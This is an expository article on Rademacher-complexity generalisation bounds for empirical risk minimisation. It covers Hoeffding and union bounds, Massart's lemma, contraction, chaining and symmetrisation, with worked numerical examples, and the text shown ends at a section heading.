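# Rademacher-complexity bounds for empirical risk minimisation with neural networks, and how union bounds combine them

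## The problem: how well training error predicts true error

Rademacher-complexity bounds are theorems from statistical learning theory, which studies what a finite set of examples can establish about other cases. They apply to any method that chooses a function by its performance on training data, including the training of neural networks. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training sets them so that the network makes small errors on examples with known answers. The bounds limit, with high probability, how much larger its errors on new inputs can be. The limit depends on the Rademacher complexity of the class of functions the method chooses from, which measures how well the class can fit random signs. It is far from settled how much of the behaviour of present-day networks these bounds explain. In *Mathematics of Data Science*, Bandeira, Singer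 and Strohmer (2026) list when and why very large networks generalise among the central open questions in learning theory.

### Risk and empirical risk

An example is a pair (x, y), where x is an input, such as a photograph, and y is the right answer for it, such as "car" or "bicycle". The training sample consists of n examples drawn independently from one unknown distribution. The guarantees below cover only new examples from that same distribution. If the photographs come from one city and the network's users live in another, the guarantees do not apply to those users.

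A loss function turns each prediction into a number between 0 and b, with 0 for a perfect answer. The simplest is the zero-one loss, which is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so that b = 1. (The squared error has no upper limit of its own, and fits this setting only if something else keeps the predictions and the answers within bounds.) For a function f, the risk L(f) is the expected loss on a fresh example, and the empirical risk L^(f), read "L-hat", is the average loss on the training sample:

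L(f) = E[ loss(f(x), y) ]

L^(f) = (1/n) · [ loss(f(x₁), y₁) + … + loss(f(xₙ), yₙ) ]

With the zero-one loss, L(f) is the error rate on new data and L^(f) is the fraction of training examples that f gets wrong. We can compute L^(f) from the sample, but to compute L(f) we would need to know the distribution.

The learner chooses from a function class F. For a neural network, F is usually the set of all functions that one architecture can produce as its weights vary. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) means choosing a function in F with the smallest empirical risk. We call this function the empirical minimiser and denote it by f^. We denote by g a function in F with the smallest true risk, which would be the ideal choice.

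People use "how well did it generalise?" for two different quantities. The generalisation gap of a function is L(f) − L^(f), the amount by which its true error exceeds its training error. The excess risk of the chosen function is L(f^) − L(g), the amount by which its true error exceeds that of g, the best function in the class. The two can differ widely. Suppose g errs on 5% of new photographs, and cars and bicycles are equally common. A function that always answers "car" errs on about half of the training sample and half of the new data, so its gap is close to zero but its excess risk is 45 percentage points. A network with no training errors and 6% errors on new data has a gap of 6 points but an excess risk of only 1. A batch of fresh examples is enough to estimate the gap. Estimating the excess risk also requires L(g), which is unknown in practice.

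Even a zero excess risk would not make the result good, because F may contain no good function. Training may also stop short of f^. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, account for both. Let h be the best predictor of any kind, inside F or not, and let f~ be the function that the training procedure actually returns. Then

L(f~) − L(h) = [L(g) − L(h)] + [L(f^) − L(g)] + [L(f~) − L(f^)]

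and the three brackets, averaged over training samples, are the approximation error, the estimation error and the optimisation error. A larger class lowers the approximation error and usually raises the estimation error. More examples lower the estimation error. The optimisation error grows with the tolerance of the training procedure, meaning how far above the minimum of L^ it may stop. Since L^ is itself only an approximation to L, there is little point in minimising it to many decimal places, and Bottou and Bousquet show that when computing time is scarcer than data, rough optimisation on more examples can beat exact optimisation on fewer.

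Rademacher bounds are about the estimation error. There are separate literatures on what networks can represent and on why gradient methods reach a low training loss.

### One function, fixed in advance

Start with a single function f that somebody wrote down before seeing the sample. Its n training losses are independent random numbers between 0 and b, each with mean L(f), and L^(f) is their average. The law of large numbers guarantees that the average approaches L(f) eventually, but gives no margin for any particular n. Hoeffding's inequality does:

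P( |L(f) − L^(f)| > ε ) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²/b²)

The probability here is over the draw of the training sample. Some samples are freakishly unrepresentative, and no theorem can rule them out, so every statement of this kind comes with a failure probability delta. Setting the right-hand side equal to delta and solving for ε gives the more useful form. With probability at least 1 − delta,

|L(f) − L^(f)| ≤ b · √( log(2/delta) / (2n) )

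where log is the natural logarithm. If only one direction matters, for instance if the worry is that L(f) exceeds L^(f), then log(1/delta) replaces log(2/delta).

For a loss in [0, 1], delta = 0.05 and n = 10,000, the bound on the gap between the empirical risk and the risk is sqrt(log(40) / 20,000), or about 0.014. A classifier that errs on 8% of the sample therefore has a true error rate between roughly 6.6% and 9.4%, at 95% confidence. The bound doesn't depend on the number of weights in f, so it is the same for a huge network as for a tiny one, provided that the 10,000 examples played no part in choosing the network. This is why a held-out test set works.

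Abu-Mostafa (2012), in the Caltech lecture *Is Learning Feasible?*, rightly calls this "verification" rather than learning. Learning means using the sample to choose among many functions.

### Why the inequality fails for the empirical minimiser

*ERM with Finite Hypothesis Classes* (Sutherland, 2025) points out that Hoeffding's inequality can't be applied directly to f^. The inequality requires the n losses to be independent, but ERM chooses f^ using the whole sample, so the loss of f^ on each example also depends on all the others. Selection also tends to make the training error of f^ lower than its true error, because ERM chooses between two equally good functions by picking the one with the lower training error on this sample.

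Abu-Mostafa uses coins as an example. If you toss one fair coin ten times, the chance of ten heads is 1 in 1,024, or about 0.1%. If you toss 1,000 fair coins ten times each, the chance that at least one of them lands heads every time is 1 − (1023/1024)^1000, or about 62%. A coin that lands heads all ten times is still fair, so its next ten tosses will give five heads on average.

Each coin can represent a classifier that guesses at random between two labels, with heads as a correct guess. All 1,000 classifiers then have a risk of 0.5. On a training sample of ten examples, ERM will more often than not return one with an empirical risk of zero, and so a generalisation gap of 0.5. For a single classifier chosen before seeing the sample, the one-sided version of Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of a gap that large to exp(−5), or 0.7%. Applying that figure to the classifier ERM returns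 would understate the probability by a factor of about ninety.

### The union bound and the finite-class result

The usual repair is to stop asking about f^ in particular and to control every function that f^ might turn out to be. If the gap is small for all functions in F at once, it is small for f^, no matter how the training procedure arrived at it. The name for this approach is uniform convergence, and for a class with finitely many functions it needs only one more tool, the union bound. For any events A₁, …, A_M,

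P(at least one of them happens) ≤ P(A₁) + … + P(A_M)

The average number of events that happen is the sum on the right. That number is at least 1 whenever any event happens, so its average is at least the probability that any event happens.

Nothing in this argument requires the events to be independent, and in learning they are not. All the functions face the same n examples, so two nearly identical functions will mislead on nearly the same samples. The union bound holds anyway, at the price of some waste. As Kakade, in *Concentration and ERM*, remarks, it is exact for events that exclude one another and usually loose otherwise, but people use it because the true dependencies are hard to work out. For the coins it gives 1,000/1,024, or 98%, where the truth is 62%. (The independence that does matter is between the examples. Hoeffding's inequality uses it, one function at a time.)

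Suppose then that F contains M functions, and say that a function is misleading on a sample if its risk and its empirical risk differ by more than ε. Hoeffding's inequality applies to each function separately, since the list of functions existed before the sample did, and makes each one misleading with probability at most 2·exp(−2nε²/b²). By the union bound, the probability that F contains any misleading function is at most M times as large. Set 2M·exp(−2nε²/b²) equal to delta and solve for ε as before. With probability at least 1 − delta, every f in F satisfies

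|L(f) − L^(f)| ≤ b · √( log(2M/delta) / (2n) )

A bound on the excess risk follows. Adding and subtracting empirical risks gives

L(f^) − L(g) = [L(f^) − L^(f^)] + [L^(f^) − L^(g)] + [L^(g) − L(g)]

The middle bracket is zero or negative, because f^ has the smallest empirical risk in the class. Each of the outer brackets is at most the deviation just derived, so the excess risk is at most twice that deviation. Sutherland trims this slightly. The function g does not depend on the sample, so it needs Hoeffding's inequality only once, to rule out that g looks much worse than it is. The M functions of the class need it only in the opposite direction. That makes M + 1 one-sided events, each with a failure probability of delta/(M + 1), and the result is

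L(f^) − L(g) ≤ b · √( 2·log((M + 1)/delta) / n )

With the same figures as before (loss in [0, 1], delta = 0.05, n = 10,000) and M = 1,000 functions, log(40,000) is about 10.6 and the two-sided deviation is 0.023, about 70% larger than the 0.014 for one function. The excess risk is then at most about 0.046. Bringing the deviation back to 0.014 would take about 28,700 examples. The deviation grows slowly with M because M enters only through its logarithm. It is 0.030 for a million functions and 0.11 for 10^100.

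### Where counting stops working

The size of the class matters a great deal for neural networks. Their weights are real numbers, so a network class contains infinitely many functions. M is therefore infinite, and so is the bound.

Every class on a real computer is finite, because each weight occupies a fixed number of bits, so the theorem applies, but its bound is too loose to be useful. A network with P weights of 32 bits each can take at most 2^(32P) settings, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 22P. With 10,000 examples and a loss in [0, 1], the two-sided bound on the deviation between training and true error exceeds 1, the largest possible loss, at roughly 900 weights. Sutherland works out a larger case, a network that takes up 100 megabytes, which is small by current standards. The counting bound requires about 28 billion examples to guarantee, with a probability of only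 one half, that ERM comes within 0.2 of the best error rate in the class.

The waste comes from the union bound, which adds a full failure probability for every function in the class, however similar the functions are. Changing one weight by 0.00001 gives a network that computes almost the same function and errs on almost the same examples, but the bound still counts it as a new function. A usable theory has to measure how differently the functions in a class can behave on n examples, rather than how many functions there are.

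Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971) took this step for infinite classes of events in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*. Their work led to bounds in terms of the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class can label in every possible way. Koltchinskii and Panchenko (2002) observed in *Empirical Margin Distributions and Bounding the Generalization Error of Combined Classifiers* that this dimension can be very large or even infinite for neural networks. That paper and *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities* (Bartlett and Mendelson, 2002) instead give bounds based on Rademacher complexity, which stays finite for many infinite classes and, in its empirical form, depends on the particular training inputs.

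## Rademacher complexity: definition and rules for calculating it

The Rademacher complexity of a class depends only on the values its functions take on the n training inputs. Adding a function that agrees with an existing one on all of those inputs leaves the complexity unchanged, and adding one that nearly agrees increases it at most slightly.

Bandeira and colleagues motivate the definition by imagining the sample split at random into two halves and comparing a function's error rates on them. If example i has the sign +1 when it lands in the first half and −1 when it lands in the second, the first half's error rate minus the second's is 2/n times the sum of sign times loss. For a single function fixed in advance, this difference is usually small. But if, for most splits, some function in the class makes far fewer errors on one half than on the other, then a function's low error on the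 examples used to choose it is weak evidence that its error will be low on other examples.

For the definition itself, let σ₁, …, σₙ be independent random signs, each +1 or −1 with probability one half. (Probabilists call them Rademacher variables, after the mathematician Hans Rademacher.) For fixed inputs x₁, …, xₙ, the empirical Rademacher complexity of F is

R^(F) = E_σ [ sup over f in F of (1/n) · ( σ₁f(x₁) + … + σₙf(xₙ) ) ]

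where "sup", the supremum, is the largest value, or the least upper bound if no function attains a largest value. The average is over the signs only. Averaging R^(F) over training samples as well gives the expected Rademacher complexity R(F).

If the functions are classifiers with values ±1, the definition has a concrete reading. The product σᵢf(xᵢ) is +1 when f predicts the random sign and −1 when it doesn't, so the average of the products is 1 minus twice the error rate. Hence

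R^(F) = 1 − 2 · E_σ [ lowest error rate that F attains on the random labels σ ]

One can estimate R^(F) by replacing the true labels with coin tosses, running ERM and measuring the training error. Bartlett and Mendelson proved that very few repetitions are necessary. For functions with values in [−1, 1], the probability that R^(F) and R(F) differ by ε or more is at most 2·exp(−nε²/2). The same bound holds if a single draw of the signs replaces the average over signs. With n = 10,000, one draw gives R(F) to within 0.027 at 95% confidence. However, the maximisation over F is hard for most interesting classes, so people more often bound complexities on paper, using the rules below, than measure them.

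### Two extremes and a case by hand

A class with only one function has complexity 0, because each σᵢf(xᵢ) averages to zero and there is nothing to maximise over. At the other extreme, a class of ±1 functions that realises every sign pattern on the sample always contains a function that matches σ exactly, so its complexity is 1.

Threshold functions lie in between. A threshold function on the real line is −1 to the left of some cut-off and +1 from the cut-off onwards. On three points in increasing order, this infinite class produces only four patterns: + + +, − + +, − − + and − − −. There are eight equally likely sign vectors. Four of them coincide with one of the patterns, and the best match then scores 1. For each of the other four (+ − −, + + −, + − + and − + −), the best threshold gets two signs right and one wrong, which gives a score of 1/3. The complexity is therefore

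R^ = (4 · 1 + 4 · 1/3) / 8 = 2/3

The complexity of the same class can be calculated for any n. Write S_k for σ₁ + … + σ_k. A threshold that gives −1 to the first k points and +1 to the rest has the sum Sₙ − 2S_k. Since Sₙ has mean zero, the complexity is 2/n times the expected maximum of an n-step random walk. For large n, this expected maximum is close to √(2n/π), so the complexity is about 1.6/√n, or 0.016 for 10,000 points.

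### The absolute value, and why constants differ

Bartlett and Mendelson's definition had an absolute value around the sum and a factor of 2/n in front. Later authors often dropped both. *Convex Risk Minimization and Conditional Probability Estimation* (2015) notes that its definition omits the original's absolute value. Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, use the definition without the absolute value as standard and the one with it for one later argument. Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues (2025), in *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity*, wrote both definitions in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. They use the absolute value for bounds on |L(f) − L^(f)|, which must hold in both directions.

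Taking the absolute value has the same effect as adding −f to the class for every f in F, so the version with the absolute value is never smaller than the version without it. The two are equal when F already contains the negatives of all its functions, as it does for a network whose output weights can take either sign. If F contains the zero function, they differ by a factor of at most 2. The difference can matter more for small classes. For example, the class containing only the constant function 1 has complexity 0 without the absolute value and about 0.8/√n with it.

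As a result, the same theorem appears with different constants in different papers. For classifiers with values ±1 and the zero-one loss, the complexity term in a bound on the generalisation gap is R(F) under the definition above. Bartlett and Mendelson write this term as half of their complexity. Bandeira and colleagues write it as 2R, where R is the complexity of the loss class and equals half of R(F). A reader who takes the complexity from one paper and the theorem from another can easily be wrong by a factor of 2 or 4.

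### Massart's lemma

For a class that produces finitely many patterns, there is a general bound. Suppose that the functions in F produce N different lists of values (f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)) on the sample, and that each list has a root-mean-square value of at most c. Massart's lemma is the inequality

R^(F) ≤ c · √( 2·log N / n )

Livni (2017), in *Rademacher Bounds and Rademacher Calculus*, gives the usual proof, which bounds an exponential instead of the maximum itself. Let a = (a₁, …, aₙ) run over the N lists. For any λ > 0,

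exp( λ · E[max over a of Σσᵢaᵢ] ) ≤ E[ exp(λ · max over a of Σσᵢaᵢ) ] ≤ Σ over a of E[ exp(λ·Σσᵢaᵢ) ] ≤ N · exp(λ²c²n/2)

The first step follows from Jensen's inequality, since the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average. The second step replaces the largest of N positive numbers with their sum, which is another form of the idea behind the union bound. The third step uses the independence of the signs to split each expectation into a product of factors (exp(λaᵢ) + exp(−λaᵢ))/2, each at most exp(λ²aᵢ²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by λ leaves log N/λ + λc²n/2. The best choice of λ makes this c·√(2n·log N), and dividing by n gives the lemma.

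On the three points, N = 4 and c = 1, so the bound is √(2·log 4 / 3), or about 0.96, while the true value is 0.67. For 10,000 points, the thresholds produce 10,001 patterns and the bound is 0.043, while the true value is 0.016. The second step causes much of this gap, because neighbouring thresholds have nearly the same sum and the proof adds them up as if they were unrelated.

Massart's lemma improves on the finite-class bound because N counts the patterns that the functions produce on the sample, not the functions themselves. The infinitely many threshold functions, for example, produce only n + 1 patterns on n points. By Sauer's lemma, a class of ±1 functions with VC dimension v produces at most (en/v)^v patterns on n ≥ v points. *Rademacher process* (Hsu, 2020) combines this lemma with Massart's to bound the complexity of such classes. The complexity is then at most √(2v·log(en/v)/n),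 however many functions the class has.

### Linear functions with bounded weights

Counting patterns is no help with real-valued functions, which usually produce infinitely many. For linear functions a direct calculation works, and bounds for networks build on it. Let F contain the functions f(x) = w·x for all weight vectors w of length at most B, and let every training input have length at most X. Because w is the same for all examples, it comes out of the sum:

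R^(F) = (1/n) · E_σ [ sup over w of w·(σ₁x₁ + … + σₙxₙ) ] = (B/n) · E_σ |σ₁x₁ + … + σₙxₙ|

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the inner product is at most B times the length of the signed sum, and a w of length B pointing in the same direction attains this value. Jensen's inequality then bounds the average length by the square root of the average squared length. Expanding the square gives terms σᵢσⱼ(xᵢ·xⱼ). Those with i ≠ j average to zero, because the two signs are independent, and those with i = j add up to |x₁|² + … + |xₙ|², which is at most nX². Therefore

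R^(F) ≤ (B/n) · √( |x₁|² + … + |xₙ|² ) ≤ BX/√n

With B = X = 1 and 10,000 examples, the complexity is at most 0.01. This bound does not depend on the number of coordinates of x, which is also the number of weights, so it is the same for a million coordinates as for ten if the lengths are the same. Kernel methods, which apply a linear function to transformed inputs, rely on this even when the transformed inputs have infinitely many coordinates.

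The middle expression is often much smaller than the last one, since a few long inputs hardly change the average squared length. Bounding the expected complexity doesn't require a strict limit on input length. Ma, Lin and Wang (2021), in *Machine Learning Theory*, require only that the squared length of an input is at most X² on average.

### Rules for building larger classes

Bartlett and Mendelson's paper is as well known for its rules for calculating complexity as for its definition. Bartlett and Mendelson worked out how complexity changes when simple functions are combined into complicated ones, so that they could bound the complexity of decision trees, support vector machines and neural networks without solving the maximisation directly. Most of the rules differ slightly between the two conventions.

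| Operation on the class | Without absolute value | With absolute value |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply every function by a constant c | complexity times \|c\| | the same |
| Add one fixed function u to every function | no change | grows by at most max\|u\|/√n |
| Form all sums f₁ + f₂, with f₁ from F₁ and f₂ from F₂ | exactly R^(F₁) + R^(F₂) | at most the sum |
| Include all weighted averages (the convex hull) | no change | no change |
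| Apply a G-Lipschitz function to every output | at most G times as large | at most 2G times as large, if the function is 0 at 0 |

The scaling rule is immediate for positive c. For negative c, the minus sign moves onto the random signs, and −σ has the same distribution as σ. The second rule holds because u adds the same amount, Σσᵢu(xᵢ)/n, to every candidate in the maximisation, and that amount averages to zero. With an absolute value around the sum it no longer cancels, hence the extra term. (The term in the table is for a factor of 1/n. Bartlett and Mendelson print the same term for their factor of 2/n, where it should be twice as large. The class containing only the zero function, with u = 1 and n = 1, is a counterexample to the printed version.)

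The Rademacher complexity of a sum of two classes is the sum of their complexities, because the functions f₁ and f₂ from the two classes are chosen independently and each part can be maximised separately. If a constraint ties the two choices together, the sum of the complexities is only guaranteed to be an upper bound.

Taking the convex hull of a class F does not increase its Rademacher complexity, even though the hull can be much larger than F. The hull contains every function p₁f₁ + … + p_mf_m with functions from F and non-negative weights that add up to 1. The signed sum of such a function is the same weighted average of the signed sums of f₁, …, f_m, so it can't exceed the largest of them. Weighted votes among a million classifiers from F therefore have no higher complexity than F. The same argument is one reason why bounds for neural networks can be independent of the number of hidden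 units.

Linear functions again make a good example. Suppose that the absolute values of the weights, rather than their squares, have a limited sum: |w₁| + … + |w_d| ≤ B. This class is the convex hull of just 2d functions, namely B times each coordinate of x and their negatives. If no coordinate of any training input exceeds X in size, Massart's lemma gives

R^(F) ≤ BX · √( 2·log(2d) / n )

*Rademacher Complexity. Examples* obtains the same bound through Hölder's inequality. Unlike the earlier bound, this one depends on the number of coordinates, but only through its logarithm. Suppose we have 10,000 images, each with a million pixels whose values lie between −1 and 1, so that an image can have length 1,000. If B = 1 limits the length of w, the earlier bound is 1·1,000/√10,000 = 10, which is too large to be useful. If B = 1 limits the sum of the absolute weights, the new bound is 0.054. However,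 the second class is smaller and only suits problems in which a few pixels carry most of the information.

### Contraction: from functions to losses

Bounds on the generalisation gap involve the complexity of the loss class, while the calculations so far are about F. The contraction rule, often called Talagrand's lemma, connects the two. A function φ is G-Lipschitz if |φ(s) − φ(t)| ≤ G·|s − t| for all s and t, meaning that its slope never exceeds G in size. The rule is that applying such a function to every output multiplies the complexity by at most G. Losses require a slightly more general form with a different function φᵢ for each example, since the loss on example i depends on the label yᵢ. *Learning Theory and Algorithms for Revenue Optimization in Second-Price Auctions with Reserve* (2013) proves this form explicitly for the definition without absolute values.

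The proof removes the functions one at a time. Fix the signs σ₂, …, σₙ and write T(f) for the part of the sum that they govern, σ₂φ₂(f(x₂)) + … + σₙφₙ(f(xₙ)). Only σ₁ is still random. It is +1 half of the time and −1 half of the time, and each case has its own maximiser, so averaging over σ₁ gives

½ · sup over f of [φ₁(f(x₁)) + T(f)] + ½ · sup over f′ of [−φ₁(f′(x₁)) + T(f′)]

= ½ · sup over f and f′ of [φ₁(f(x₁)) − φ₁(f′(x₁)) + T(f) + T(f′)]

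≤ ½ · sup over f and f′ of [G·|f(x₁) − f′(x₁)| + T(f) + T(f′)]

The inequality is the Lipschitz property. Next comes the one clever step. Exchanging f and f′ changes nothing in the last line, so we may always name them so that f(x₁) is the larger of the two values, and then the absolute value bars are unnecessary. Without them, the supremum splits again into two:

½ · sup over f of [G·f(x₁) + T(f)] + ½ · sup over f′ of [−G·f′(x₁) + T(f′)]

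This is the average over σ₁ of sup [σ₁·G·f(x₁) + T(f)], so replacing φ₁ with multiplication by G has not decreased the total. Repeating this for the remaining examples, one at a time, gives G·R^(F).

This argument fails when the definition includes an absolute value, because the supremum no longer splits in the same way. Hsu omits the proof for that version because it has many separate cases. That version also requires φ(0) = 0. Without this condition, φ could be the constant function 1. Its slope is zero, so the rule would give complexity 0, but the complexity of a constant function with the absolute value is about 0.8/√n.

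To use the rule on a loss, let φᵢ(t) be the loss of predicting t when the answer is yᵢ. The logistic and hinge losses, both common in classification, have G = 1, so the loss class is no more complex than F. The squared error has no overall Lipschitz constant, but its slope is at most 4c if predictions and answers all lie between −c and c.

The zero-one loss jumps, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant G for real-valued scores. When f takes only the values ±1, the loss equals (1 − yᵢf(xᵢ))/2, and the rules for scaling and for adding a fixed function make the complexity of the loss class exactly half that of F. The labels drop out because σᵢyᵢ is again a random sign. For real-valued scores, Bandeira and colleagues use a loss that is never below the zero-one loss and falls linearly from 1 to 0 as yᵢf(xᵢ) rises from 0 to a chosen margin γ. Its Lipschitz constant is 1/γ, so the complexity of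 the loss class is at most BX/(γ√n) for the linear functions above.

### Covering numbers and Dudley's integral

Some classes can't be built from simple pieces using the operations in the table. Another way to bound a class's Rademacher complexity is to approximate the class by finitely many functions and apply Massart's lemma to those. The distance between two functions is the root-mean-square difference of their values on the sample. The covering number N(ε) is the smallest number of functions such that every f in F lies within ε of at least one of them.

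With a single scale ε, the argument is short. Swapping f for its nearest neighbour in the cover changes the signed average by at most ε, by Cauchy–Schwarz, and Massart's lemma handles the cover. If every function in the cover has a root-mean-square value of at most c, then

R^(F) ≤ ε + c · √( 2·log N(ε) / n )

A smaller ε lowers the first term and raises the second. For a class with P adjustable parameters, log N(ε) is typically about P·log(1/ε), as long as small changes in the parameters cause only small changes in the function. Jiao and colleagues use this estimate for networks with smooth activations. The resulting bound is of order √(P/n) up to logarithmic factors, so it is little use when P exceeds n.

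Dudley's entropy integral improves on this by using many scales at once, a technique called chaining. Start with the zero function as a crude approximation to everything in F, where c is now the largest root-mean-square value in the class. Then take covers at scales c/2, c/4, c/8 and so on, and reach each f by a chain of corrections from one cover to the next. A correction that ends at scale ε has size at most ε + 2ε = 3ε, because its two ends lie within ε and 2ε of f. The number of possible corrections is at most N(ε)². Massart's lemma therefore charges 3ε·√(4·log N(ε)/n), or 6ε·√(log N(ε)/n), for that step. Fine covers contain many functions, but the corrections between them are small. Adding up the steps and comparing the sum with an integral gives, for any α between 0 and c/2,

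R^(F) ≤ 4α + (12/√n) · ∫ from α to c/2 of √(log N(ε)) dε

The 4α term bounds the error that remains when the chain stops. Kakade, in *Dudley's Theorem and Packing Numbers*, lets the integral run to infinity instead of stopping at c/2. This makes the bound somewhat larger if covering the class at scales between c/2 and c takes more than one function. Above c the integral adds nothing, because one function covers the whole class. Sonoda and colleagues have a machine-checked proof of the version that stops at c/2.

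For the thresholds, N(ε) is about 2/ε², regardless of n. The integral converges even at α = 0, and the bound is about 12/√n. This is the right rate, without the √(log n) factor in Massart's bound. But the constant is large. For 10,000 points, Dudley's integral gives 0.12, while Massart's lemma gave 0.043 and the true value is 0.016. It would take roughly 10^30 examples for Dudley's bound to become smaller than Massart's on this class. Chaining is useful for showing how complexity depends on n and on the class, but its standard constants shouldn't be expected to give tight numerical bounds.

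### VC dimension and Gaussian complexity

The VC dimension is a whole number that depends only on the function class. It applies to two-valued functions and describes the worst possible set of points. Rademacher complexity also depends on the inputs and the scale of the outputs, and it applies directly to real-valued functions. In the extreme case where all n training inputs are identical, a class of ±1 functions can produce only two patterns, so its empirical complexity is at most about 0.8/√n even if its VC dimension is infinite.

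Bartlett and Mendelson showed that Rademacher bounds can never be much worse than VC bounds, because the complexity of a class with VC dimension v is at most a constant times √(v/n). However, a particular upper bound on the complexity can be worse. For linear functions of ten coordinates with BX = 1,000 and n = 10,000, the norm bound is 10. If only the sign of w·x matters, we can use the class of signs instead, which has VC dimension 10 and complexity at most 0.13 by Sauer's and Massart's lemmas. Multiplying w by a positive constant never changes the sign, so limiting the length of w doesn't change this class. With a million coordinates and BX = 1, the VC bound is useless and the norm bound is 0.01, although using the norm bound to bound classification error requires a margin.

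Gaussian complexity has the same definition as Rademacher complexity, except that independent standard normal variables replace the signs. With the same factor of 1/n, the two satisfy

√(2/π) · Rademacher ≤ Gaussian ≤ √(2·log(2n)) · Rademacher

A standard normal variable is a random sign times an independent random absolute value. The mean absolute value is √(2/π), so the left-hand inequality follows from Jensen's inequality. The right-hand inequality follows from contraction, because the largest of n such absolute values is at most √(2·log(2n)) on average. For most classes in this section the two complexities differ only by a constant factor, but the gap can be logarithmic. Suppose a class consists of all functions that equal 1 or −1 at one training input and 0 at the others. Its Rademacher complexity is exactly 1/n. Its Gaussian complexity is the expected largest absolute value of n standard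 normal variables, divided by n, which is larger by a factor of about √(2·log n).

Rademacher complexity is thus the sharper of the two, up to a constant, and it suits bounded losses well, but Gaussian complexity has better tools for functions with several outputs. The contraction proof above handles one number per example, whereas the loss of a network that scores m categories depends on m numbers. Bartlett and Mendelson used Slepian's lemma, a comparison theorem for normal variables, to prove that a G-Lipschitz loss of m outputs has Gaussian complexity at most 2G times the sum of the Gaussian complexities of the m output classes, if the loss is bounded and is zero when all outputs are zero.

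## A bound that holds for every function in the class at once

The union bound dealt with a finite class one function at a time. Rademacher complexity makes it possible to deal with the whole class together, by studying a single random number, the uniform deviation

Φ = sup over f in F of [ L(f) − L^(f) ]

Φ depends only on the training sample. The proof first bounds the average of Φ over training samples, then shows that Φ is rarely much larger than this average.

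Here z is an example (x, y), ℓ_f(z) is the loss of f on z, and the loss class H is the set of all functions ℓ_f.

### Symmetrisation

The average of Φ is hard to handle because L(f) depends on the unknown distribution. The trick is to replace L(f) with another empirical risk. Imagine a second sample z′₁, …, z′ₙ from the same distribution, independent of the first. Statisticians call it a ghost sample, since nobody ever collects it. Let L^′(f) be the average loss of f on the ghost sample. Its mean is L(f), so

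E[Φ] = E sup over f of E′[ L^′(f) − L^(f) ] ≤ E sup over f of [ L^′(f) − L^(f) ]

where E′ averages over the ghost sample only. On the right, the choice of f may depend on the ghost sample as well as on the training sample, and this extra freedom can only raise the result.

The difference L^′(f) − L^(f) is 1/n times the sum of the terms ℓ_f(z′ᵢ) − ℓ_f(zᵢ). Now exchange zᵢ and z′ᵢ for one particular i. The two examples are independent and have the same distribution, so the exchange leaves the expectation as it was. But it reverses the sign of the i-th term, and it does so for every f at once. We may therefore put any combination of plus and minus signs in front of the n terms, or average over random signs:

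E sup over f of (1/n) · Σσᵢ[ ℓ_f(z′ᵢ) − ℓ_f(zᵢ) ]

≤ E sup over f of (1/n) · Σσᵢℓ_f(z′ᵢ) + E sup over f of (1/n) · Σ(−σᵢ)ℓ_f(zᵢ) = 2R(H)

The inequality holds because the second line allows a different function in each sum. The expected supremum of each sum is then R(H), since −σᵢ is also a random sign. Therefore E[Φ] ≤ 2R(H).

The factor of 2 is sometimes necessary. Suppose the inputs have a continuous distribution and F contains, for every finite set of inputs, a classifier that is right on that set and wrong everywhere else. Each of these classifiers has a risk of 1, because a finite set of inputs has probability 0. One of them is right on the whole training sample, so its empirical risk is 0 and Φ = 1. On the sample, the losses can form any pattern of zeros and ones. The pattern that best matches the random signs has a loss of 1 wherever the sign is +1 and 0 elsewhere, which gives R(H)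 = 1/2. Therefore 2R(H) = 1, and the bound is exact.

In other cases the factor is larger than necessary. If the labels are fair coin tosses independent of the inputs, every ±1 classifier has a risk of 1/2 and the labels act as the random signs. The average of Φ is then exactly R(H), which is half the bound.

### McDiarmid's inequality

An average alone doesn't give a guarantee for the one sample that the learner has. McDiarmid's inequality does for a general function of independent examples what Hoeffding's inequality does for an average. If changing the i-th example, with the others fixed, never moves the function by more than cᵢ, then

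P( Φ − E[Φ] ≥ t ) ≤ exp( −2t² / (c₁² + … + cₙ²) )

Changing one example changes L^(f) by at most b/n and does not change L(f). This holds for every f, so the supremum of the deviation also changes by at most b/n. The squares of these bounds sum to n·(b/n)² = b²/n over the n examples, so by McDiarmid's inequality the supremum exceeds its expectation by t or more with probability at most exp(−2nt²/b²).

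The proof of the inequality reveals the examples one at a time. After k of them are known, let M_k be the average of Φ over the remaining ones, so that M₀ = E[Φ] and Mₙ = Φ. Because the examples are independent, learning the k-th one changes the distribution of none of the others, and given the earlier examples M_k can vary only within an interval of length b/n. Hoeffding's lemma states that a random number with mean zero in an interval of length c satisfies E[exp(λ·number)] ≤ exp(λ²c²/8). Applying it to the n steps in turn gives

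E[ exp(λ(Φ − E[Φ])) ] ≤ exp( λ²b²/(8n) )

By Markov's inequality, the probability that Φ exceeds its mean by t or more is at most exp(−λt + λ²b²/(8n)). This bound is smallest at λ = 4nt/b², where it equals exp(−2nt²/b²).

Setting the probability equal to delta and adding the bound on E[Φ] gives the central theorem. With probability at least 1 − delta, every f in F satisfies

L(f) ≤ L^(f) + 2R(H) + b · √( log(1/delta) / (2n) )

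The last term, the confidence term, is the same as in the one-sided Hoeffding bound for a single function fixed in advance. If F contains only that function, then R(H) = 0 and the theorem reduces to Hoeffding's inequality. Making the bound hold for every function in the class therefore adds only 2R(H).

For the threshold functions on 10,000 distinct points, R(F) was 0.016. With the zero-one loss, 2R(H) is also 0.016, and the confidence term at delta = 0.05 is 0.012. These two terms add up to 0.028, so with probability at least 95% over the draw of the sample, every threshold function has a true error rate at most about 2.8 percentage points above its training error.

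The same bound holds for L^(f) − L(f), because −H has the same complexity as H. Requiring both bounds to hold at once only changes log(1/delta) to log(2/delta), as with Hoeffding's inequality.

Bartlett and Mendelson's original theorem has a confidence term of √(8·log(2/delta)/n) for losses in [0, 1], which is 0.054 for the same n and delta. They subtract from each loss its value at a prediction of zero, because their contraction rule requires functions that are 0 at 0. Changing one example can then change the supremum by up to 2/n, and the subtracted part needs its own concentration bound. The definition of Rademacher complexity without absolute values avoids both problems.

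### A version that can be computed from the sample

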